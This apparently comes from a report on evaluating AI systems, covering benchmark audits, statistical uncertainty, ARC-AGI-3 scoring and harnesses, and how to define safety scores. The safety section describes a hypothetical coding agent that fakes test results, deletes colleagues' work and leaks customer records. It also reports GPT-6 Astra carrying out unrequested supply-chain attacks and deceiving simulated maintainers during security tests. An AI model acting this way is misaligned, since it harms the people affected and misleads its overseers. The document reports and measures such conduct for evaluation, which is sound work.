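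Benchmarks sometimes mark correct answers as wrong. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard benchmark for coding, consists of 500 real programming problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that scored 90% would have failed only 50 problems, so it would have passed at least 32 of the faulty ones, perhaps by luck or because it had memorised the published fix. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. In another audit in 2026, it estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, were broken.

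In January, METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks in its suite and changed 53, in some cases only to correct the human completion time. It usually did so because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task allowed cheating.

An audit of only the failed tasks will find tests that reject correct answers, but it will probably miss tests that accept wrong ones, since those are mostly among the tasks that models pass. It can also inflate the score. If the engineers examine only the coding agent's 65 failures and delete 16 with faulty tests, the score rises from 67.5% to 73.4%, while any faulty tests among the 135 passes remain. It's safer to check every item before the run, for example by confirming that a known correct solution passes and a deliberately wrong one fails. If faults turn up later, the testers should remove the same items for every system and publish the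 scores from before and after the removal.

### How many tasks, how certain and at what cost

If an agent succeeds on a share p of n tasks, chance typically moves the result by the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side is the usual 95% interval. For a score of 80%:

| Number of tasks | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 72% to 88% |
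| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 77.5% to 82.5% |

Ten times as many tasks make the interval only about three times narrower. If a rival scores 85% on a different set of 100 tasks from the same source, the five-point lead could easily be luck, because the interval for the difference is about 10 points either way. With 1,000 tasks each, it is about 3 points either way and the lead is convincing. (The formula fails at 0% and 100%, where it gives an interval of no width. This matters most for rare failures in safety tests.)

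Rerunning the same tasks reduces uncertainty much less than adding new ones. Suppose 100 tasks divide as GPT-5's did: the agent always succeeds on a third, always fails on a third and has an even chance on the rest. With one run per task, the 95% interval is about 10 points either way. Six runs per task narrow it only to about 8 points, because repeats reduce the random variation only on the tasks with an even chance. If the testers treated the 600 runs as 600 separate tasks, they would report an interval of 4 points either way and greatly overstate their certainty.

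The interval can be very wide for the best models because few benchmark tasks are hard enough to make them fail. In April, METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the newsletter Understanding AI noted. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on this suite are unreliable.

An interval also doesn't cover every kind of error. METR's enlarged suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had human timings for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about human times widened the intervals by only 14%, but that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's figures are therefore better evidence of the pace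 of progress than of what a particular model can do.

A report should give the cost beside the score, for the reasons Martínez-Plumed and colleagues gave. Suppose a more elaborate harness lets the coding agent fix 147 bugs instead of 135, but raises the bill from $400 to $1,800. The average cost per fix rises from $2.96 to $12.24, and each of the 12 extra fixes costs about $117. That may be a low price for fixing a bug that has shut down a payment system, but far too much for correcting a spelling mistake in a menu.

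### Results task by task

Readers can compare two systems much more precisely from results for each task than from totals. Suppose agent A solves 80 of 100 tasks and agent B solves 85. B might solve every task that A does and five more. If the agents were equally good, all five tasks on which they differ would favour the same agent about one time in 16. Or B might solve 15 tasks that A fails, while A solves 10 that B fails. Equally good agents would split those 25 tasks at least that unevenly about two times in five. The totals are the same in both cases, but only the first is much evidence that B is better.

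Task-level results also allow the breakdowns that Burnell and colleagues asked for. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, inside the company, agents completed 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

OpenAI's figures also give some idea of how benchmark results carry over to real work. In October its agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, up from 23% in March. METR's newest benchmark results are far higher. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies partly on a report in *The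 Information*, says that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

The update also included work that no program can mark. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. For work like this, a report should name the judges and describe their standard, since there's no answer key to publish.

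In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam says that benchmark horizons are badly misleading. He puts the 80% horizon on real in-house tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively.

Part of that gap arises because the two sides measure different people's time. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If so, a three- or fourfold gap remains, which is still large enough to make a schedule badly wrong. A report that gives a horizon in hours should therefore state whose hours they are and what kind of tasks they cover.

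### How hard the testers tried

A score of 135 out of 200 is absolute in that it doesn't depend on how other systems did. It still depends on elicitation, the testers' work to draw out an ability the system already has, which may include trying other harnesses, rewording the prompts, repairing a tool or raising the budget. If a harness cuts off long error messages, an agent may fail to fix bugs that it could have fixed with the full text. A better-prepared team might then get a higher score from the same agent.

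METR does this work on a small development set, where it chooses the harness and fixes spurious failures before it runs the main test. Testers who tune on the main test can mistake luck for skill. In the example of 100 tasks in three equal groups, the best of 20 equally good prompts would typically score about 5 points above their average by chance.

Time also limits the effort. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release, used five tasks and called the evaluation preliminary. Poor performance after ten days of testing is only weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, and OpenAI had to approve the post on GPT-5.6 Sol, though METR reports that it changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request. Readers should know who ran the tests, how long they had and who could change the text.

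Comparisons between models are least reliable when one model gets more tuning effort than another. If a developer spends months tuning a harness for its own model but runs a rival's model with default settings, part of its lead will come from the tuning. The developer could publish two scores for each model, one with default settings and one with the best settings anyone found. A customer who won't change the defaults needs the default score, while someone who wants to know whether a model could carry out a cyberattack needs the best score.

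## How to report generalisation

"Generalisation" covers both breadth, which is how many kinds of task a system can do, and efficiency, which is how little experience it needs to learn a new one. Each needs its own figure. A program that masters any board game after ten matches but can do nothing else is efficient but narrow. A language model that writes contracts, verse and software because its training data contained millions of examples of each is broad, but that breadth shows little about how fast it would learn something new.

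The coding agent scored 20% on bugs in the company's private language after receiving one manual and three worked examples. This score measures how efficiently the agent generalises, but it is almost no evidence of how broadly it does so, because it covers only one new kind of task.

### Skill that data can buy

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that a high score on a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can reach any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Inferring intelligence from skill works for people because nobody is born knowing a game like chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that are useful for other tasks too. A chess program may owe its strength to the people who wrote it, in which case the intelligence is largely theirs. Chollet has no objection to performance scores when the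 user only wants the task done exactly as specified, but considers them inadequate when a system has to handle situations its developers didn't plan for.

He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a scope of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and how difficult the generalisation is. With the notation simplified, the definition is:

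I = average over all tasks T in the scope of [ v(T) × G(T) / (P(T) + E(T)) ]

| Symbol | Meaning | For the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| I | The system's intelligence over the scope | The figure that the engineers would like to have |
| Scope | The set of tasks under consideration | Fixing bugs in languages that are new to the agent |
| v(T) | How much it matters that the system reaches a set level of skill at task T | Higher for a language that the company uses daily |
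| G(T) | Generalisation difficulty: how much of a good solution the training situations leave the system to work out | Low if the test bugs resemble the three examples |
| P(T) | Priors: how much of the solution the system has before it starts to learn | What it already knows about similar languages |
| E(T) | Experience: how much relevant information it receives while learning | The manual and the three examples |

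Suppose two agents reach the required skill on a task where G is 0.6 and v is 1, and both have priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.2 and scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second needs experience of 0.9 and scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.6. More data or built-in knowledge increases the denominator and so lowers the score. If the test closely resembles the training material, G is near zero, and even a perfect performance scores almost zero.

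Nobody can compute the full formula, which also averages over the different courses of training a system might follow. Chollet measures G, P and E by the length of the shortest computer programs that would solve the task, and it has been proved that no general procedure can find the shortest program. Even a rough estimate would require knowing what a language model learned about the task from its training data, which developers seldom publish. The definition is still useful as a list of what testers must hold constant or disclose.

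### Counting actions

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, whose latest benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3*, turns the definition into something countable. It consists of 135 small games on a grid of coloured cells (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to press keys or click on cells, watch what changes, guess the goal and then achieve it, over a series of levels that build on one another.

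The games contain no words, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". They rely only on what the designers call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and that some things move with a purpose. The designers set these limits to try to make P roughly equal for every player. For E, the foundation counts only actions, meaning moves that affect the game, and not the reasoning between them.

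If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI system takes a, the rule is:

level score = (h / a)²

With a baseline of 10 actions, a system that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The last case only illustrates the formula, because in official runs the foundation stops a system at five times the human number of actions, so a completed level scores at least 4%. ARC Prize's documentation caps a level's score at 115%, so a system that finds a shortcut by chance gains little. The formula printed in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%.

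Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. Suppose the baseline on every level is 10 actions, and a system takes 10, 10, 20 and 40 actions on the first four and never finishes the fifth:

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.0625 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 26.7%

It completed 80% of the levels, but its score could not have exceeded 66.7% at any speed, because a game's score is capped at the weighted share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of all game scores.

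Ten members of the public tried each game, and the baseline for a level is the median among those who completed it (the slower of the middle two if an even number did). A game qualified if at least two of the ten finished the whole game. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore true of people as a group, but an ordinary person might well get stuck on several.

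momom2, in *momom2 s shortform*, calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the metric to get the result. The complaint is that the rule sets successful humans at 100% by definition, punishes anything slower and hides anything faster, so that it comes close to a yes-or-no test of matching people. That overstates it, since a system that needs a quarter more actions than the baseline still scores 64%. But squaring does squeeze weak systems together near zero. One that finished the first level of every five-level game in 3.7 times the human number of actions, and nothing else, would score about 0.5%.

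### From 0.50% to 62.7%

The best models scored roughly that when the benchmark was released in March 2026. The paper lists Claude Opus 4.6 first, with 0.50%. On 3 September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, the one meant for comparing providers.

The two figures are not strictly comparable. When the benchmark came out, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 0.25% for Opus 4.6. In April, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), ARC Prize moved the baseline from the second-best human to the median and raised the cap from 1.0 to 1.15. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explained that one unusually efficient person should no longer set the standard. Opus 4.6's score doubled and overtook Gemini's,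 although neither model had changed.

The prompt changed as well. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which announced a record of 1.5%, mentions new wording that explicitly says the model can carry notes from one move to the next. A model that did not do this in March might have done better under the later prompt. But neither change comes close to explaining a rise of more than a hundredfold, most of which happened within two months. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month.

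On the same day that ARC Prize published the 62.7%, it published 99.9% for Astra in a second harness, called Provider Adapter. It ran both at several settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through before it moves:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
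| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

In the Standard harness, the runs that scored higher also cost less, because Astra finished games in fewer moves when it reasoned harder about each one, and every move requires a call to the model. With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly affected the score. ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This figure presumably comes from the adapter run, since such efficiency would be hard to reconcile with the lower score in the Standard harness.

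### Who did the generalising

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises that the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, were the same in both runs. The headline suggests that the extra 37 points came from the harness software. Whether that is fair depends on what the software contributed.

The two harnesses differ in memory. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapter preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and compresses the record when it grows long. The adapter gives Astra no information about the games, so Astra still has to work out each game's rules and goal.

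The foundation had earlier tested quite different harnesses, which it hired researchers to build around three public games and then ran on others. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another game. The researchers had worked out strategies that happened to suit the first game, so they, rather than the model, did much of the generalising there. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, neither game was among the three that the researchers worked from, so the strategies carried over to one new game and failed on the other. *ARC-AGI-3* nevertheless takes the result as proof that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games.

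Chollet has since taken much the same position. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built to solve the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use, provided that developers report the settings and the cost. He was responding to a jump in GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action, to 38.3% with OpenAI's own memory settings. The higher score put it ahead of Opus 5, which had previously led by a wide margin.

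The 99.9% is a legitimate figure for the system a customer would use, and it is arguably the fairer comparison with people, who also remember their recent thoughts. The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing developers. However, it measures a mixture of learning and note-taking, so quoting it as the model's "real" ability to generalise means choosing to count forgetfulness as a lack of intelligence. ARC Prize states in its testing policy that the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions", and labels the results separately.

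Later results show the same pattern. The Standard figures for the newer models in this table come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a short news article, and need confirmation. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's list of results in November, which doesn't name the harness:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
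| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness not stated) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With full memory, the leading models score too close to the ceiling for the benchmark to separate them. Without it, they range from 50% to 81%, and Fable leads, although it trails GPT-6.2 with full memory. That lead is uncertain because ARC Prize tests frontier models on 55 games and runs each configuration once. If a system scored either 0% or 100% on each game, the choice of games could by chance move a score of 70% by 12 points either way. Real scores vary less, but a gap of 11 points between two models could still be luck. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans a successor, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027.

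### Breadth and the shape of failure

A system that learns unfamiliar games efficiently may still be useless at writing a letter. Measuring breadth requires many kinds of tasks and a way to tell whether a system does well across all of them or only some. "Levels of AGI" proposes measuring breadth but doesn't specify which tasks should count.

For the second part, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues proposed a metric in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021). It builds on the same curve of success against difficulty as Burden and Hernández-Orallo's measures, and capability is again the area under it. If p(h) is the chance that an agent succeeds at difficulty h, then:

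capability C = ∫ p(h) dh

spread = √( 2 ∫ h · p(h) dh − C² )

generality = 1 / spread

The spread is large if the agent's successes and failures overlap over a wide range of difficulty, and zero if there is a clean cut-off. Three invented agents, tested on tasks spaced evenly from difficulty 0 to 10, all solve half of them:

| Agent | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing above | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
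| Success falls steadily from 100% at 0 to 0% at 10 | 5 | 2.9 | 0.35 |
| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |

A manager can give the first agent every task below 5 without checking its work. The third agent has only about a 50% chance of completing even the easiest task. It makes sense to print the spread instead of its inverse, because the spread is in the same units as difficulty and never becomes infinite.

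The result depends heavily on how testers measure difficulty. A model that multiplies twenty-digit numbers but misreads clocks has a very large spread if difficulty is measured by how hard tasks are for people. The spread may be small if difficulty is measured by how often other models fail, since other models misread clocks too. The metric also doesn't account for how varied the tasks are. A program that only plays chess has perfect generality by this formula if it solves every chess problem up to some level and none beyond it. Testers therefore have to compute the metric on a varied set of tasks or separately for each kind of task.

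### Profiles of demands

Benchmark labels such as "reasoning" or "coding" don't fully define a kind of task, because a single question can require several abilities at once. Fixing a bug in payroll software may require logic, knowledge of tax rules and the persistence to read forty files. If an agent fails, we can't tell why from the label "coding".

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues address this in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, 2026). Their method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), uses 18 scales, which cover several fields of knowledge and abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and modelling other people's minds. Each scale has a written rubric, which a language model uses to label every test question with the level the question demands on that scale, from 0 upwards.

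The testers then look at how a system's success falls as the demand on one scale rises, and record the level at which it succeeds about half the time. Those levels, side by side, are the system's profile. The payroll bug might demand level 3 in logic and level 4 in knowledge of tax. An agent with abilities of 4 and 2 on those scales will probably fail, and its owner knows to supply the tax rules and leave the logic alone. (These numbers are invented.)

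The atypicality scale bears directly on generalisation because it rates how unlikely a question, or something very similar, is to have appeared in textbooks, in exams or on the internet. If an agent's success falls sharply as atypicality rises while the other demands stay the same, the agent is relying on familiarity.

Because the scales apply to any question, the profile can also predict results on tasks outside the original test, which is an advantage over an average. Zhou and colleagues found that predictions from demand levels beat predictions from models trained on the text of the questions, especially on new kinds of task. But language models apply the rubrics, and a model that misjudges what makes a question hard will distort every profile based on its labels. The profile also cannot reveal a weakness that none of the scales measures.

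### Jagged abilities

Researchers often call AI systems "jagged", meaning that they do some very difficult things well and some easy things badly. On the generality metric, a jagged system has a large spread when difficulty is measured by how hard people find the tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* objects that the term is imprecise and offers an explanation instead. It argues that current reasoning models can automate a field if their training covered enough knowledge of the field and there is an exact way to check whether an answer is right. Programming meets both conditions, with tests that either pass or fail providing the exact check.

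If that is correct, models are strongest where developers had data and automatic checks, and paid for both. A buyer could then guess at a model's weaknesses by asking whether anyone could have built such a check for the task. Models would probably be weak at negotiating with a supplier, for example, because nobody can mark the result automatically. The explanation fits METR's finding that models did poorly at designing new evaluations, a task that also has no answer key. The rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to reconcile with it, unless developers have since trained on similar games, because the paper predicted that the benchmark would be hard for models that depend on training in a field.

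ARC Prize's three benchmarks provide a simple example of how uneven a profile can be. These figures come from ARC Prize's list of results. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are still puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
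| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small have similar scores in the first two columns, but one scores 28 times as much as the other in the third. Part of that gap comes from squaring, which pushes slow solvers' scores towards zero, and the models may have used different harnesses. Still, the comparison depends heavily on which benchmark is reported, even though all three come from one organisation and are meant to test how well a system handles novelty. Averaging the three columns would give Inkling 60%, a score it didn't get on any of them.

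### What to print

A generalisation entry needs a profile by task type, the gap between familiar and unseen tasks, and the experience that the system had. For the invented coding agent, the engineers might print this:

| Item | Entry for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Profile by task type | Fixing bugs 67.5% (135 of 200); adding small features 48% (24 of 50); moving data between databases 12% (6 of 50) |
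| Familiar tasks | 58% (29 of 50) on recent bugs from private projects in a common language |
| Unseen tasks | 20% (10 of 50) on bugs in the company's own language; the company's engineers need about as long for these as for the familiar ones |
| Gap | 38 points (95% interval 20 to 56) |
| Experience given | One manual and three worked examples; no practice runs |
| With more experience | 44% (22 of 50) after 30 worked examples |
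| Memory | Keeps its reasoning within a bug and nothing between bugs |
| Possible contamination | The 200 old bugs are public, so assume that the model has seen them; the private projects and the company's language have never left its servers |

The engineers chose the two sets of 50 bugs so that they take equally long to fix. Otherwise, an agent could seem to generalise badly only because the unfamiliar bugs were harder. The rival agent, which scored 60% on the unseen language after three examples, might reach 64% after 30. It would then have learned nearly everything it was going to learn from the first three, while the company's agent more than doubled its score between three and 30 examples and may still be improving. Testing only at three examples would have hidden this difference, so it's worth testing at two or three amounts of experience.

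Contamination occurs when test questions, or close variants of them, appear in the training data. It distorts these entries in different ways. In the profile, it creates false strengths. If the answers to one benchmark have leaked, that task type will stand out, and readers will mistake the high score for ability.

A leak can make the measured gap too wide or too narrow, depending on which set it affects. The agent scored 67.5% on the old public bugs and 58% on the recent private ones. If it memorised some of the old fixes, using the old bugs as the familiar set would make the gap too wide. The 9.5-point difference has an interval of about 15 points either way, so it neither shows memorisation nor rules it out. A leak in the unseen set makes the gap too narrow, because the agent seems to generalise when it is only remembering.

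A leak makes the amount stated in the experience entry false. An agent that has already met thousands of bugs in the "new" language did not learn it from three examples. Its apparent efficiency comes from extensive earlier training, which Chollet warned can hide how well a system generalises.

Searching the training data for exact copies of test puzzles isn't enough to show that a model has generalised. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can have a model generate puzzles similar to the public ones, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning, repeatedly. After millions of these, the private puzzles may be largely familiar to the model even though none has leaked. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta when reasoning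 about grids of plain numbers. ARC puzzles use those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, though it could have learned the colours from the public puzzles alone, and it doesn't show how much the training raised its score.

Engineers can check generalisation by comparing scores on public and private tasks. ARC Prize accepts outside submissions only if the two scores are within 10 percentage points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The tolerances differ because the sets are not equally hard, and the designers have found it difficult to say which is harder. The April paper describes the public games of ARC-AGI-3 as easier than the private ones, whereas the current policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set on which the foundation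 tests frontier models. Equal scores on the two sets would suggest generalisation if the sets were equally hard, but contamination of the public set if the public games were harder. Engineers should therefore measure the difficulty of both sets with people, or with a system that cannot have seen either, before they interpret the difference in scores.

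## Deciding what the safety score covers

The safety score covers only stated harms under stated conditions, so it is narrower than the usual meaning of "AI safety". *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for the whole effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which is a field of work, so it can't be scored. The safety score also excludes qualities that only sometimes accompany safety, such as the repeatable behaviour that Burden and Hernández-Orallo call control.

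The result therefore depends heavily on what the testers state. In the performance test, the invented coding agent edited the tests on 9 of the 65 bugs it failed to fix, or 14%. In the 500 runs on bugs it could not fix, it edited the tests 3% of the time. Both figures are correct for the same agent and the same harm, but the bugs differed and the instructions may have too. Testers should make these choices before the first run, because anyone who makes them afterwards can pick the version that makes the system look best.

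### Which harms, and to whom

Suppose the engineers reread the logs of those 500 runs. Besides the 15 in which the agent faked a test result, they find five in which it deleted a colleague's unfinished work and two in which it pasted customers' records into a public bug report. No run contains more than one of these.

| Harms counted | Runs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Faked tests only | 15 | 3.0% |
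| Harm to the company's engineers | 20 | 4.0% |
| Harm to its customers | 2 | 0.4% |
| Any of these | 22 | 4.4% |

The company's managers might reasonably look at the 4.0% first, whereas a customer would care only about the 0.4%.

A published list of harms saves testers from writing their own and lets readers compare systems. One such list comes with AILuminate, a benchmark for chat models from MLCommons, an industry consortium. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes version 1.1, which has 12 categories of hazard in three groups:

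| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons |
| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, intellectual property, privacy |
| Contextual | Specialised advice (such as medical or legal advice), sexual content |

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* sends the system a set of prompts, and specialised evaluator models flag responses that break a written standard. The share of responses that do so determines the system's grade, both overall and for each hazard: Poor, Fair, Good, Very Good or Excellent.

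This definition is usable because anyone can look up what it includes, but it is narrow. Each test is one prompt and one response, so MLCommons leaves out hazards that need a longer context, such as bias. The definition also doesn't cover what an agent does with its tools, so the coding agent could earn an Excellent and still paste customers' records into a bug report. MLCommons describes its separate projects for deliberate attacks and for agents in *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

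### Misuse by people and the system's own conduct

A person may ask a system for help with something harmful, or the system may do harm that nobody asked for. These risks need different tests. If the coding agent refused all 100 requests to write malware, its failure rate for misuse would be 0%, but its failure rate for its own conduct would still be 4.4%.

In September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published results from testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The test was a simulated security exercise, with the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra went beyond the exercise and completed an attack on outside software projects in 29.2% of runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. The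 attacks included deceiving the simulated developers who maintained the software. Nobody had requested these attacks, so a test of how often Astra refuses harmful requests would not have found them.

AISI's main caveat is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. But similar behaviour has also occurred outside a simulation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test of what models could do, including whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks. The agents had access to the open internet, and some safety filters were off. Although the test was not designed to study the agents' own conduct, they took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

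### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A safety score based on capability can differ greatly from one based on propensity (what the system does unasked), and two measures of propensity can also disagree. Astra and Sol provide an unusually clear example:

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Took control of a hardened simulated network when told to | 11 of 11 completed runs | None |
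| Completed an unrequested attack during a security exercise | 29.2% of runs | 6.3% of runs |
| Serious misconduct flagged in simulated everyday coding work | 34 flags in 54,218 tasks | 73 flags |

The first row comes from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, which describes another AISI test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons to be cautious about this test, including that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended and that there was no security team to respond. The last row comes from OpenAI's simulation of its internal coding tasks. OpenAI reported that Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more severe kinds of misbehaviour, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*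 gives the counts.

Astra is more than four times worse than Sol on AISI's figure but about twice as good on OpenAI's. Both figures can be right because the tests covered different work. AISI gave the models a security exercise, which involves attacking things and tests where the models stop. OpenAI used ordinary programming work, where few tasks offer a reason to attack anybody. A bank that wants a coding assistant should probably give more weight to OpenAI's comparison, although OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result. A firm that wants an automated security tester should look first at AISI's.

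Capability also affects the second row, because AISI's percentages count completed attacks. If two models each started an attack in 30% of runs, but one always finished and the other finished a fifth of the time, they would score 30% and 6%. AISI found that Astra also engaged in attack activity more often than Sol, so greater skill probably doesn't fully explain its higher score. A report can avoid this ambiguity by counting attempts and completions separately.

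### The bare model and the product

AISI switched off safeguards in both of its tests, so neither shows how often customers would see such behaviour in ordinary use of Astra. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should report results for a model both before and after mitigation. They define a pre-mitigation model as one with no safety measures, which refuses nothing. The post-mitigation model is the one customers use, trained to refuse harmful requests and with any filters in place. Developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse in the same process, so they may have to build the pre-mitigation version specially. Astra with only its classifiers off probably falls between the two.

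A model can score very differently with and without safeguards. Suppose the coding agent's underlying model writes working malware for 60 of 100 requests without safeguards, and the finished product does so for 2. A buyer who receives only the second figure may wrongly think the model is harmless. That figure shows how well the safeguards hold against the attacks the testers thought of, but users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safeguards. Customers may also be able to retrain the model in ways that remove its refusals, and thieves may copy its weights. The first figure is an estimate of how often the model would write malware in those cases, and it is probably low because testers rarely draw out everything a model can do.

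Bowen and colleagues combine the two results as follows:

| | Product reliably refuses | Product often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | Probably safe to release, even as downloadable weights | May be safe now, but needs better safeguards before a more capable model |
| **Dangerous capability found** | May be safe as a restricted online service with well-protected weights | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

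According to a review of company disclosures in early 2025, only OpenAI had reported both pre- and post-mitigation results in detail, for its o1 model. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without defining the term, and gave no results for the finished product. Google reported only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5, and said that refusals had increased but not how often the model refused. Meta's one sentence on chemical, biological and nuclear risks for Llama 3.1 did not make clear which version it had tested. Alibaba gave basic post-mitigation results for Qwen-2, and DeepSeek gave no safety results for V3. These findings are now dated, but the same omissions are still worth looking for in new reports.

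Bowen and colleagues also tried the method on four then-current models. They had no access to pre-mitigation versions, so they estimated the models' dangerous knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were mild enough for the models to answer. They then had a language model turn the questions into open requests like those a real attacker might make, and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe.

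| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

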